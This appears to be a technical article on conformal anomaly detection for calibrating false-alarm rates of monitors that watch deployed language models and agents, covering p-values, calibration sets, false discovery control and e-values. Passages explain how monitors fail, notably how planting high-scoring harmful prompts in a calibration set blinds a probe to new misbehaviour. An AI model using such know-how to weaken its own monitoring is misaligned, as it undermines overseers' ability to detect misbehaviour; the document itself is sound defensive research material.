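# Conformal prediction for anomaly detection and false-alarm control in deployed AI systems

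## How a monitor's score becomes a p-value

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that attach a stated error rate to a machine-learning model's output, however the model works. Its use for finding unusual items is called conformal anomaly detection. A detector scores a new item, and the method compares that score with the scores of items known to be normal. The result is a p-value, a number between 0 and 1 that is small when few normal items score as high as the new one. If an operator raises an alarm only when the p-value is at most some level α, say 0.01, then on average at most 1% of normal items will trigger an alarm, provided that old and new normal items come from the same source.

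Companies that deploy language models and AI agents can use such a rate because nobody can read all the traffic. Instead, they run monitors, which are programs or models that watch the deployed system and give each item a suspicion score. An item may be a message, a session or a whole task. The monitor may be meant to detect a user's attempt to extract forbidden help (a jailbreak) or misbehaviour by the system itself. Someone then has to decide which scores raise an alarm. Nearly all traffic is benign, so the false-alarm rate (the probability that a benign item raises an alarm) matters a lot.

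### What monitors produce

Many monitors are classifiers made by fine-tuning language models to label text as safe or unsafe, and they output a probability for the label "unsafe". They catch jailbreaks well but are expensive. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest on LessWrong, a classifier about as capable as the model it watches can double the cost of running the system. Activation probes add almost nothing to that cost. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, whose input is the watched model's hidden states, the numbers that the model already computes as it processes text. Its raw score is a weighted sum of those numbers and has no natural scale.

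A developer can also have another model read the transcript and rate it, perhaps from 0 to 10. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes broadly similar work at OpenAI, where reasoning models review real interactions and draw on users' responses to find cases where the deployed model did something wrong.

A score of 0.8 can be common or rare among benign sessions, depending on the monitor. One monitor might score one benign session in ten that high, and another only one in a hundred thousand. The usual measures of a detector depend only on whether it scores bad items above benign ones, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves them unchanged. Squaring every score, for instance, turns 0.8 into 0.64 but preserves the ranking. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) calls such scores heuristic. Practitioners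 pick thresholds for them by intuition or by looking at plots, and usually learn the false-alarm rate only once the system is running.

A monitor's false-alarm rate can change sharply even when its ranking of harmful and benign items barely changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the thresholds of activation probes to flag 1% of benign prompts, then updated the underlying language model without changing the probes or thresholds. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons.

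A classifier's probability often can't be taken at face value. In the comparison of guard models in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers but had less reliable confidence estimates. Even the best-calibrated model had an average gap of about 0.09 between stated confidence and observed accuracy. In the experiments in *UniGuard* (2026), an uncalibrated guard model's confidence shifted between interfaces, for example from chat to agentic use. A rule that sent low-confidence cases to a human, with its threshold tuned on development data, would have sent most cases.

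Even a perfectly calibrated probability of harm is not a p-value. Suppose that, in a test set that is half harmful and half benign, 80% of the items a classifier scores at 0.8 are harmful. In traffic with 20 harmful sessions per million benign ones, the same score corresponds to odds of harm of about 1 to 12,500. The 80% figure does not determine how often benign items score 0.8 or higher in either setting, so that rate has to be estimated from benign items.

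### The calibration set and exchangeability

The operator collects a calibration set of n benign items that were not used to build the monitor, runs the monitor on them, and keeps the n scores. Developers can do this for a monitor that is already in service. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software, for example, can wrap a finished detector and calibrate it on held-out normal data.

The calibration set needs to be separate from the training data because a probe tends to give low scores to the benign examples it learned from. If those examples were also used for calibration, new benign items would score high by comparison, and the false-alarm rate would exceed its stated level. Even a small share of mislabelled items causes the opposite problem, because misbehaviour hidden in the calibration set takes the top ranks and makes new misbehaviour look ordinary. Shire and Kim reset a probe's threshold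 to a 1% false-alarm target using 1,000 supposedly benign prompts, among which they had planted the highest-scoring harmful prompts. With 1% of the set poisoned, the probe flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. A 1% threshold leaves roughly ten of the 1,000 prompts above it, and the ten planted prompts had filled those places.

The whole method depends on the assumption that the n calibration items and one new benign item are exchangeable. Random items are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering, as defined in *Machine-Learning Applications of Algorithmic Randomness* (Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders, 1999). Someone who saw all n + 1 items in shuffled order could therefore do no better than chance at guessing which one was new.

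Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than the usual one in machine learning, that data are drawn independently from a single fixed distribution. Such draws are exchangeable, but so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, which are not independent. Exchangeability is still easy to violate. A monitor may be calibrated on single messages but used to score whole sessions. Consecutive items from one long conversation resemble each other more than items from different users do. Drift, a change in the traffic or the model over time, makes old calibration data unrepresentative.

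Calibrating on curated test data is a common mistake. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a nominal 5% false-alarm rate using Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied them to benign prompts from real users. The false-alarm rate for the MTK detector, which compares a prompt's internal representation with those of benign and malicious reference prompts, ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across four language models.

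No assumptions are needed about bad items. They may come from any distribution, though ideally one that differs from the benign distribution.

### The p-value and its guarantee

Let c be the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score. The split conformal p-value is

p = (1 + c) / (n + 1)

where "split" refers to the division of the data into a part for building the monitor and a part for calibrating it. The rule is to raise an alarm when p ≤ α.

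With n = 999 benign calibration sessions, the denominator is 1,000. If a new session scores 0.80 and six calibration sessions scored 0.80 or more, then p = 7/1,000 = 0.007. This is below α = 0.01, so the session raises an alarm. If the monitor tended to give higher scores and 120 calibration sessions had reached 0.80, p would be 0.121 and there would be no alarm. The operator does not have to compute p for each session. Since p ≤ 0.01 exactly when at most nine calibration scores are as high as the new one, the operator can use the tenth-highest calibration score as the threshold and raise an alarm whenever a new score exceeds it.

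The guarantee is that P(p ≤ α) ≤ α for a benign item exchangeable with the calibration set. The proof uses only ranks. Let R be the number of the n + 1 scores that are at least as high as the new one. R includes the new score, so R = 1 + c and p = R/(n + 1). Let k be the largest whole number not exceeding α(n + 1). The rule then raises an alarm exactly when R ≤ k.

Suppose first that no two scores are equal. R is then the new item's rank, counted from the top. Under exchangeability, the new item has a 1/(n + 1) chance of landing in each of the n + 1 places, so its chance of landing in the top k is k/(n + 1), which is at most α.

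If scores can tie, call an item "high" when at most k of the n + 1 scores, including its own, are at least as high as its own. At most k items can be high, because all of them score at least as high as the lowest-scoring high item, and by definition at most k items do. By exchangeability, all n + 1 items have the same chance of being high. These chances add up to the expected number of high items, which is at most k, so each chance is at most k/(n + 1), and therefore at most α.

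The argument doesn't depend on the distribution of the scores or how the monitor computes them, and it holds for any n. Rescaling is harmless because it preserves ranks; squaring positive scores, for example, leaves every p-value unchanged. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives a sharper result for continuous scores, where the p-value of a benign item is uniform on the values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), ..., 1. However, the probability α is an average over possible calibration sets, and any particular set may give a higher or lower rate.

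### The smallest possible p-value

Since c cannot be negative, p cannot fall below 1/(n + 1). With 999 calibration sessions, any session that scores above the highest benign score gets p = 0.001, no matter how far above it is. An operator who set α at 0.0005 would never see an alarm. A level α is usable only if n is at least 1/α − 1, which means 99 benign items for a rate of 1%, 999 for 0.1%, and 99,999 for one in 100,000. These numbers are easy to reach for chat messages but can be impractical for long agent tasks, because someone may have to check each task before it can count as benign.

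These minimums are for a guarantee that holds on average, and a stricter guarantee needs more data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which deals with activation monitors for agents, requires 95% confidence that the chosen threshold has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. This takes 59 independent benign units, compared with 19 for the average guarantee. Even the highest of n benign scores is too low a threshold if all n fall in the lower 95% of the benign distribution. That happens with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59.

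Hennhöfer and colleagues describe some ways around a small calibration set. One is to train the detector several times on different parts of the data and calibrate on the part left out each time, so that every benign item is used for both training and calibration. This gives finer p-values but weaker or more conditional guarantees than the split method. Another replaces the ranks with a smooth curve fitted to the calibration scores. The p-values can then be arbitrarily small, but they come from extrapolating the curve beyond any benign item observed, and Hennhöfer and colleagues say that this variant is not conformal and does not guarantee error rates.

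### Origins

The formula above goes back to Royal Holloway, University of London. In *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility*, Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk (1999) wanted a confidence value for each prediction of a support vector machine, a type of classifier. They added the new example to the training data under each possible label in turn and re-solved the optimisation problem, which gave a measure of every example's "strangeness". The p-value of a label was the share of examples, including the new one, that were at least as strange as the new one.

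They were interested in classification, but one by-product of their work was close to anomaly detection. They used "credibility" to mean the p-value of the label the algorithm chose. If even the best label has a low p-value, the example does not fit any label well. In a test of telling eights from other digits, the algorithm got three of 100 handwritten digits wrong, and all three had a credibility below 5%. Vovk and colleagues explained low credibility as a sign that the training data are not random or that the new example does not resemble them, as when a letter turns up among digits. They also defined a measure, which they called a lottery, whose average is at most 1 when the data are as assumed. Statisticians now call this an e-value, and large e-values are suspicious.

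The early method had to retrain the model for every new example. The split form, which trains once, followed in 2002.

The use of conformal prediction for alarms came from ship surveillance. Laxhammar and Falkman applied it to vessel traffic in *Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection in streaming vessel data* (2010) and set out the general algorithm, the Conformal Anomaly Detector, in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories* (2012). An unexpected stop or a departure from the usual route can point to smuggling, piracy or a drunken crew, but such events are rare and analysts watching every track get tired. They wanted a detector with few settings to tune and a false-alarm rate close to a chosen level. Their version of the p-value breaks ties with a random number, which makes the rate exact, whereas the formula above only guarantees a rate no higher than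 the chosen level. In *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories* (2015), they confirmed on vessel trajectories that the alarm rate was well calibrated.

They also faced a problem that arises in AI monitoring. A detector that learns from all past traffic will also learn from the anomalies in it, but having a person label everything would defeat the purpose of the detector. As a compromise, they had a person check only the alarms and added every item except the confirmed anomalies to the reference data, which still let in anomalies that raised no alarm.

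### What a small p-value does not establish

A p-value of 0.001 means that a benign session would score this high only about 0.1% of the time. It does not mean that this session has a 0.1% chance of being benign. The probability that the session involves misbehaviour also depends on how common misbehaviour is and on the monitor's power, which is the probability that a session with real misbehaviour raises an alarm.

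The two readings differ greatly when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a service handles a million benign sessions and 20 bad ones, and its monitor has a power of 50% at α = 0.001. The monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms and 10 true ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. The table gives results for other assumptions.

| α | Power | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
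|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 0.00001 | 50% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.00001 | 20% | 10 | 4 | 29% |

Even a perfect detection rate barely helps, because false alarms still far outnumber true ones. A stricter α helps a great deal, though it requires at least 99,999 calibration sessions and in practice will also reduce power somewhat, as in the last row. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false, which is different from the false-alarm rate. Hennhöfer and colleagues liken the false discovery rate to the fraction of investigators' effort that is wasted. In the first row, the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, as guaranteed, yet about 99% of alarms are false. An alarm from such a system is a reason to look at a session, but on its own it is poor evidence that anything happened.

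The guarantee does not cover missed bad sessions. The proof above would hold even for a monitor that gave each session a random number, because random numbers are also exchangeable. Its p-values would be valid, but it would flag bad sessions at the rate α, the same rate as good ones. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), on a detector that learns only from safe examples, includes the same caution in its section on thresholds: controlling false positives does not by itself bound the share of unsafe items that get through.

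When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated their detectors on real-user prompts, they controlled false alarms better, but large gaps in coverage appeared. Some detectors with a high AUROC caught few attacks from particular jailbreak families. Measuring power requires examples of misbehaviour, real or staged, no matter how many benign sessions the calibration set contains. The resulting figure applies to misbehaviour of that kind.

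### Repeated chances to alarm

So far each session has had one chance to raise an alarm. But many monitors score every message or every agent action, so a session has many chances to raise an alarm if the operator stops it at the first one. The same happens when several detectors score the same session.

Say there are K checks, each with a false-alarm rate of α. If the checks are independent, a benign session passes all of them with probability (1 − α)^K, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

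1 − (1 − α)^K.

For α = 0.001 and K = 100, this is 9.5%. The service with a million benign sessions would then have about 95,000 false alarms instead of the planned 1,000.

Checks within one session are rarely independent, since a user who writes one odd message tends to write more. Without independence, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session is at least α, the chance for a single check, and at most Kα, the sum of the chances for all K checks (capped at 1). It equals α when all the checks give false alarms in the same sessions, and reaches the upper limit when no two give one in the same session. In the example, the range is 0.1% to 10%, which is too wide to plan a review team around.

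One cautious approach is to run each of the K checks at α/K, which keeps the total false-alarm probability at or below α however the checks depend on one another. Because p-values have a floor, this can take many calibration items. A total of 0.001 spread over 100 checks again requires 99,999.

The alternative is to choose the alarm unit, the unit in which alarms are counted, before calibrating. If the unit is the session, the operator gives each benign calibration session a single score, such as its highest message score, and compares the new session's score, computed the same way, with those. Each session is then one test, and 999 benign calibration sessions are enough for α = 0.001.

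Laxhammar and Falkman noticed that this method also works while a track is still unfolding, as long as the score never falls as the track gets longer, as with a running maximum. The p-value then never rises, so a track that raises an alarm partway through would also raise one at its end. Repeated checks therefore flag the same benign tracks as a single check at the end, and the false-alarm rate stays at α however often the operator looks. Early detection is somewhat harder, because a session of ten messages has to outscore the maxima of complete benign sessions, some of which are hundreds of messages long.

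## Outlier tests with one calibration set: Bates and colleagues

The guarantee P(p ≤ α) ≤ α averages over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. If a thousand companies each collected their own benign sessions and set a threshold this way, their false-alarm rates would average at most α. But each company uses a single calibration set until it recalibrates. If the benign sessions in that set happened to score low, the threshold is too low and the company gets too many false alarms every day. Statisticians call the averaged guarantee marginal, and they call a guarantee that holds for the set in use calibration-conditional.

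Bates and colleagues measured the gap between the two guarantees and found a way to close it. Most of their results assume that scores are continuous, so there are no ties, and that benign items are drawn independently from one distribution. These results depend on independence in a way the basic guarantee did not. For example, thirty sessions from each of 100 users carry less information than 3,000 sessions from different users.

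### The false-alarm rate of one calibration set

Suppose k = α(n + 1) is a whole number. The operator raises an alarm when a new session scores above the k-th highest calibration score. For each calibration session i, let Uᵢ be the share of benign traffic that scores above it. With continuous scores and independent sessions, the n values Uᵢ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Higher calibration scores have smaller U values, so the realised false-alarm rate is the k-th smallest of these n uniform random numbers.

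That number is at most x exactly when at least k of the n values are at most x, so

P(rate ≤ x) = Σ C(n, j) xʲ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k, ..., n.

Differentiating cancels all but one term and leaves a density proportional to xᵏ⁻¹(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1) = α, as the marginal guarantee requires, and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2).

With n = 999 and α = 0.01, k is 10. The false-alarm rate has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. 90% of calibration sets give a rate between roughly 0.5% and 1.6%, and about 46% give a rate above 1%. An operator who planned for 10,000 false alarms on a million benign sessions could easily get 6,000 or 15,000, and could not tell which from the calibration scores alone.

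The standard deviation of the false-alarm rate is about 1/√k of the mean, where k is the number of calibration scores at or above the threshold, so the relative spread depends on k and not simply on n. In an example from Bates and colleagues with 1,600 calibration points, a rate above 12% is very unlikely when the target is 10%, but a rate above 1.5% is still quite possible when the target is 1%. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the target requires k = 100, or about 10,000 benign sessions for a 1% target and 100,000 for a 0.1% target.

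### The smallest sample that can certify a threshold

An operator who wants confidence in one particular threshold can set it higher than the marginal rule does. The realised rate exceeds α when fewer than k of the uniform values fall below α, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. With 999 sessions and α = 0.01, moving the threshold from the tenth-highest score to the fifth-highest cuts the chance of a rate above 1% from 46% to about 3%. It also lowers the average rate to 0.5%, but the monitor will miss some misbehaviour that the lower threshold would have caught.

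The highest threshold the data can support is the top calibration score, where k = 1. That threshold is still too low with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, by the argument that gave 0.95ⁿ for a 5% rate. Let δ be the chance of a bad calibration that the operator will accept. Then (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ requires

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For α = δ = 0.05, this gives the 59 benign units mentioned earlier. With δ still at 0.05, a rate of 1% requires 299 units and a rate of 0.1% requires 2,995, about three times the 999 required for the marginal guarantee. Lowering δ to 0.01 raises the requirement for the 0.1% rate to 4,603.

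A sample of the minimum size makes the monitor insensitive. With 2,995 sessions and the threshold at the top score, the average false-alarm rate is 1/2,996, a third of the rate the operator allowed. A single unusual benign session also sets the threshold for all other sessions.

### Calibration-conditional p-values

The binomial calculation covers one threshold that the operator chose in advance. A procedure that uses the p-values to set the threshold needs a guarantee that holds for every threshold at once. Bates and colleagues therefore adjust the p-values so that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the chance that a new benign item's adjusted p-value is at or below t is no more than t, for all t between 0 and 1.

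The construction starts from the ordered uniform values U₍₁₎ ≤ ... ≤ U₍ₙ₎. If a p-value equals i/(n + 1), the share of benign traffic with a p-value that small is U₍ᵢ₎, which may be larger than i/(n + 1). Bates and colleagues therefore find numbers b₁ ≤ ... ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every U₍ᵢ₎ is at most bᵢ, and they report bᵢ in place of i/(n + 1). These numbers depend only on n and δ, so the same list works for any monitor.

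Many lists satisfy this condition, and the choice matters most for the smallest p-values. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, a textbook bound (the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality) adds about 0.039 to every p-value, so no session could raise an alarm at 1%. A list based on a generalised Simes inequality is much tighter for small p-values, raising the smallest from about 0.001 to 0.0046. Bates and colleagues use a third list for their experiments on real data. It combines the Simes values with a large-sample approximation, and they tune the result by simulation until the joint probability is right.

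Adjusting p-values with the Simes list reduces power. A p-value of 0.025, for example, becomes 0.0377. To raise an alarm at 1%, a session's score must exceed the fourth-highest of the 1,000 calibration scores. It would only have to exceed the tenth-highest under the marginal rule, or the sixth-highest under the binomial calculation for a single threshold at the same 90% confidence. An operator who will only ever use one fixed threshold therefore does better with the binomial calculation.

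### Testing many sessions at once

At the end of a day, an operator may have p-values for m sessions and want a list of those worth investigating. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is the standard way to control the false discovery rate of such a list. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the target rate, and flags the sessions with the k smallest p-values.

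Take ten sessions and q = 0.1, so that the limits rise in steps of 0.01:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.120 | 0.05 | no |

The other five p-values, from 0.26 to 0.93, are above their limits. The largest rank whose p-value is within its limit is 4, so the procedure flags four sessions, including the third, whose p-value is above its own limit. Running each test at q/m = 0.01 would have flagged only the first.

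This works for roughly the following reason. If the procedure flags k sessions, its cut-off is kq/m. At most m sessions are benign, and each would fall below a fixed cut-off of kq/m with probability at most kq/m, so the expected number of false alarms among the k is at most kq. This argument is only rough because the cut-off depends on the p-values. An exact proof requires a condition on how the p-values depend on each other, and independence is enough.

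Conformal p-values from one calibration set are dependent. If the calibration scores happen to be high, every new session ranks lower and all the p-values rise together. Bates and colleagues prove that this is positive regression dependence. Loosely, learning that one benign session has a high p-value never makes high values less likely for the others. Under this kind of dependence, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is known to keep the false discovery rate at or below q times the benign share of the sessions.

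Other procedures are unreliable when p-values are correlated. For example, an operator might check whether a day's traffic contains any misbehaviour with Fisher's test, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values. The correlation between any two benign p-values is only 1/(n + 2), but its effect accumulates in a sum over thousands of sessions. With three new sessions per calibration session, a nominal 5% test gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time on average in large samples, and at least 71.7% of the time for the worst tenth of calibration sets.

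### Why rare misbehaviour needs a large calibration set

No p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), which creates a further problem. The k-th smallest p-value can meet its limit of kq/m only if k is at least m/(q(n + 1)). Deng and Fu (2026) point out in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* that the procedure must therefore flag at least that many items or none.

With a million sessions, n = 999 and q = 0.1, the procedure must flag at least 10,000 sessions or none. Only about 1,000 benign sessions will reach the lowest p-value of 0.001, and 20 sessions with misbehaviour would hardly change that total, so the procedure will almost always flag nothing. It still controls the false discovery rate, because a day without alarms counts as having no false ones. Flagging as few as ten sessions would take about a million benign calibration sessions.

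Adding randomness can remove the floor, so that a session in the top rank gets a random p-value between 0 and 1/(n + 1). Deng and Fu prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure remains valid if each session gets its own independent random draw. Assigning the smallest draws to the highest-scoring sessions breaks this guarantee, and they give an example with two tests in which the false discovery rate exceeds its bound. Even valid randomisation adds no information about the far tail of benign scores, and they conclude that it does not generally replace a larger calibration set.

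### The experiments

Bates and colleagues designed their experiments around the company with one calibration set. In the simulated version, each of 100 practitioners received 1,000 points to train a detector and 1,000 to calibrate it, drawn from a 50-dimensional mixture distribution. Each practitioner then used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at q = 0.1 to screen 100 test sets of 1,000 points, 10% of them outliers. Ordinary conformal p-values kept the false discovery rate below 10% on average across practitioners, but the rate was often higher for individual practitioners. The adjusted p-values, with δ = 0.1, kept it below 10% for at least 90 of the 100 practitioners.

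The real-data version used seven public datasets, a standard detector called an isolation forest, and about 1,100 to 2,000 calibration points. Outliers again made up a tenth of each test set. The target was q = 0.2, and the procedure included Storey's correction, which estimates the share of benign items and loosens the limits accordingly. The table compares ordinary and adjusted p-values on five of the datasets. The "unlucky" column gives the 90th percentile of the false discovery rate across calibration sets.

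| Dataset | Average false discovery rate | Unlucky false discovery rate | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.196 → 0.163 | 0.228 → 0.198 | 0.981 → 0.980 |
| KDDCup99 | 0.194 → 0.131 | 0.230 → 0.168 | 0.754 → 0.684 |
| Credit card | 0.191 → 0.162 | 0.228 → 0.202 | 0.679 → 0.611 |
| Digits | 0.202 → 0.052 | 0.266 → 0.173 | 0.417 → 0.096 |
| Mammography | 0.187 → 0.056 | 0.286 → 0.170 | 0.176 → 0.059 |

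On the other two datasets the detector found almost nothing with either kind of p-value. The adjustment barely reduced detection where the detector separated outliers cleanly, but elsewhere it removed most of the power. On the handwritten digits, the share of outliers detected fell from 42% to 10%, while the false discovery rate with an unlucky calibration set fell from 27% to 17%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed outlier does. A tenth of the items in these tests were anomalous, which also makes them much easier than monitoring a service where misbehaviour occurs in one session in 50,000.

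Even a calibration-conditional false discovery rate is an average over many days of traffic, and on a given day the share of alarms that are false can be much higher. An operator who sees a short list and raises q to get a longer one also loses the guarantee. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, give a bound on the realised share that holds at every threshold simultaneously. The joint distribution of benign p-values depends only on n and m, so they simulate it from uniform random numbers and derive a curve that, with a chosen confidence such as 90%, caps the number of benign items below every threshold. Dividing the cap at a threshold by the number of items flagged there bounds the false share. The operator can therefore choose the threshold after seeing the list.

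### Decisions in a stream

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure requires all the p-values before it can flag anything, but an operator who wants to stop a session in progress has to decide at once. Online procedures set a threshold for each new item based only on earlier decisions. In one called LORD, the threshold is a small base amount plus a contribution from each past alarm, and these contributions shrink over time. A run of alarms raises the threshold, because one more false alarm would be a smaller share of the total, and a long stretch without alarms lowers it. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that online procedures are more conservative in practice than the batch version because they cannot use later p-values.

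In *Context-Aware Online Conformal Anomaly Detection with Prediction-Powered Data Acquisition*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2025) apply LORD to conformal p-values to control a version of the false discovery rate in which old alarms gradually lose weight. The proof requires the p-values to be independent over time, so the method uses a new batch of data each time it calibrates on real data. If an operator has only one fixed calibration set, the p-values are not independent, because they all depend on the same calibration data.

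Fresh benign data are hard to collect, so Farzaneh and Simeone first screen items with synthetic data. For each item, the system computes a provisional p-value Q from simulated calibration data. With probability γQ, where γ is between 0 and 1, it keeps Q. Otherwise it collects real calibration data, computes the real p-value P and uses P/(1 − γ). Suspicious items have a small Q, so they nearly always get real data. The final p-value is valid no matter how poor the simulation is. A benign item keeps a Q of at most t with probability at most γt, and its P/(1 − γ) is at most t with probability at most (1 − γ)t, so its final p-value is at most t with probability at most t. The "context" in the title is a known condition, such as a patient's age group, and γ can be higher in contexts where the simulator is good.

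They tested the method on 7,200 thyroid patient records and 10,000 simulated records of conflicts in a mobile network, with a target of 0.1 and 100 random splits. The versions that used real calibration data stayed below 0.1, while versions calibrated only on synthetic data sometimes exceeded it. In the thyroid test, ordinary fixed thresholds often caught more anomalies but tended to exceed the target. The p-value formula as printed weakens the guarantee because it lacks the 1 in the numerator, so a benign item that scores higher than every item in its calibration batch gets p = 0. This happens with probability 1/(n + 1), or about 2% for a batch of 48 records, the most the thyroid data allow when spread over 50 time steps.

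### Undetected anomalies in the calibration set

All of these guarantees assume that the calibration set is clean. An operator who samples past traffic will probably include some misbehaviour that nobody noticed. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, worked out what this does to the false-alarm rate. Suppose the set contains n₀ benign items and n₁ hidden anomalies, and let F be the expected share of those anomalies that score at or below the alarm threshold. Then

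P(false alarm) ≤ α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F).

If the monitor works well, most hidden anomalies score above the threshold, F is small, and the false-alarm rate falls below α. Suppose the ten highest scores in a calibration set of 999 all belong to hidden anomalies. With α = 0.01, the lowest of the ten is the threshold, so F is 0.1 and the bound drops from 1% to about 0.1%. The operator is reassured by the small number of alarms, but the monitor misses new misbehaviour, as it did with Shire and Kim's poisoned calibration sets.

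The false-alarm rate can rise above α only if hidden anomalies tend to score lower than benign items, and even then the increase is small. With F = 1, the bound is α(1 + n₁/(n₀ + 1)), so 5% contamination in the calibration set would raise a 1% rate to at most about 1.05%.

The loss of power is the larger problem. Bashari and colleagues ran tests on six image collections with α = 0.01, mixing the same share of outliers into the training and calibration data. At 1% contamination, the average false-alarm rate was 0.8%, and removing the outliers from the calibration set would have raised power by 17%. At 5% contamination, the rate was 0.4%, and removing them would have nearly doubled power.

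Deleting the highest-scoring calibration items as probable anomalies also deletes the highest-scoring benign items, which makes the threshold too low. At 5% contamination, this raised the false-alarm rate to 3.6%, more than three times the target. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person label the 50 highest-scoring items and remove only the confirmed anomalies. This kept the rate at 0.8% and recovered most of the lost power, giving 1.79 times as many detections as the contaminated set, compared with 1.96 times for a perfectly clean set. Their proof of approximate validity requires the number of labels to be at most α(n + 1), so using 50 labels at α = 0.01 requires at least 4,999 calibration items. Using the 50 labels on a random sample to build a small clean set detected nothing, because the smallest possible p-value with 50 calibration items is 1/51, or about 0.02.

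## Watching a language model's output step by step: e-valuator and the CRC monitor

Online procedures such as LORD test finished items one at a time. A language model's solution to a maths problem and an agent's series of tool calls are instead produced over many steps, and checking them at each step lets an operator stop a bad output early. But each check is another chance to raise a false alarm on an output that would have turned out fine. If the checks were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, a good 20-step output would trigger at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

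An operator could wait for several suspicious steps in a row before raising an alarm, but might then miss short harmful outputs. The guard model in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) scores a response token by token. A single threshold reacts to isolated spikes, but a rule that needs a long run of high scores can never catch a harmful answer of two or three tokens. HaloGuard therefore raises an alarm on two consecutive high scores or one very high score. Such rules can reduce false alarms, but they do not set the false-alarm rate in advance.

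### The hypothesis that e-valuator tests

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) builds on verifiers, which are models that score each step of another model's work. The score is usually a probability that the final result will be correct, so a low score is suspicious. Some verifiers are ordinary language models that are given the transcript and asked for a probability. Others are process reward models, which are trained to judge individual reasoning steps.

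Stopping every output whose probability of success is below 1% can stop far more than 1% of the correct outputs. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example, worked out here for 100,000 outputs. The verifier gives 99,000 of them a score of 0.005 and the other 1,000 a score of 0.5, and both scores are accurate probabilities of success. Then 495 outputs in the low group and 500 in the high group are correct. The rule stops 495 of the 995 correct outputs, a false-alarm rate of about 50%.

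E-valuator instead treats each output as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the output will be correct, which means that its scores come from the distribution of score sequences that correct outputs produce. The alternative is that they come from the distribution for wrong outputs. The aim is

P(alarm at some step, given a correct output) ≤ α.

The test statistic after step t is the density ratio

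Mₜ = p_wrong(S₁, ..., Sₜ) / p_correct(S₁, ..., Sₜ),

where S₁, ..., Sₜ are the scores so far. It starts at M₀ = 1 and grows when the scores look more like those of wrong outputs.

Suppose a verifier can answer only "low" or "high", and its answers are independent of one another. It answers "low" on 20% of steps in correct outputs and on 50% of steps in wrong ones. Each "low" multiplies M by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each "high" multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the answers are low, low, high, low and low, then M is 2.5, 6.25, 3.9, 9.8 and 24.4 after each step. Real scores depend on one another, and the ratio accounts for this because it uses the joint density of the whole sequence.

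### E-values, test martingales and Ville's inequality

In a correct output, the next factor in this example averages 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the expected next value of M is its current value, whatever has happened so far. The same is true of any density ratio. Given the past, the next factor is p_wrong(s)/p_correct(s), where s is the next score. Averaging over correct outputs weights this ratio by p_correct(s), which cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of p_wrong(s) over all s, which is 1.

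A non-negative process that starts at 1 and has this property is called a test martingale. M behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets, at fair odds, that the output will be wrong. If the output will be correct, no betting strategy can make money on average, so a large M is evidence against the null hypothesis.

At any fixed step, M is an e-value: it is non-negative, and its average is at most 1 when nothing is wrong. An e-value reaches 1/α with probability at most α, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. This is Markov's inequality, and it covers a single look at a single step. Ville's inequality, from 1939, covers all steps together:

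P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

To prove it, suppose the gambler quits on first reaching 1/α. The average stays at 1, because quitting a fair game does not change it. Let q be the probability that the gambler has quit by step t. In those cases the gambler holds at least 1/α, so q × 1/α ≤ 1, which gives q ≤ α. This is true for every t, so the bound holds however long the game lasts.

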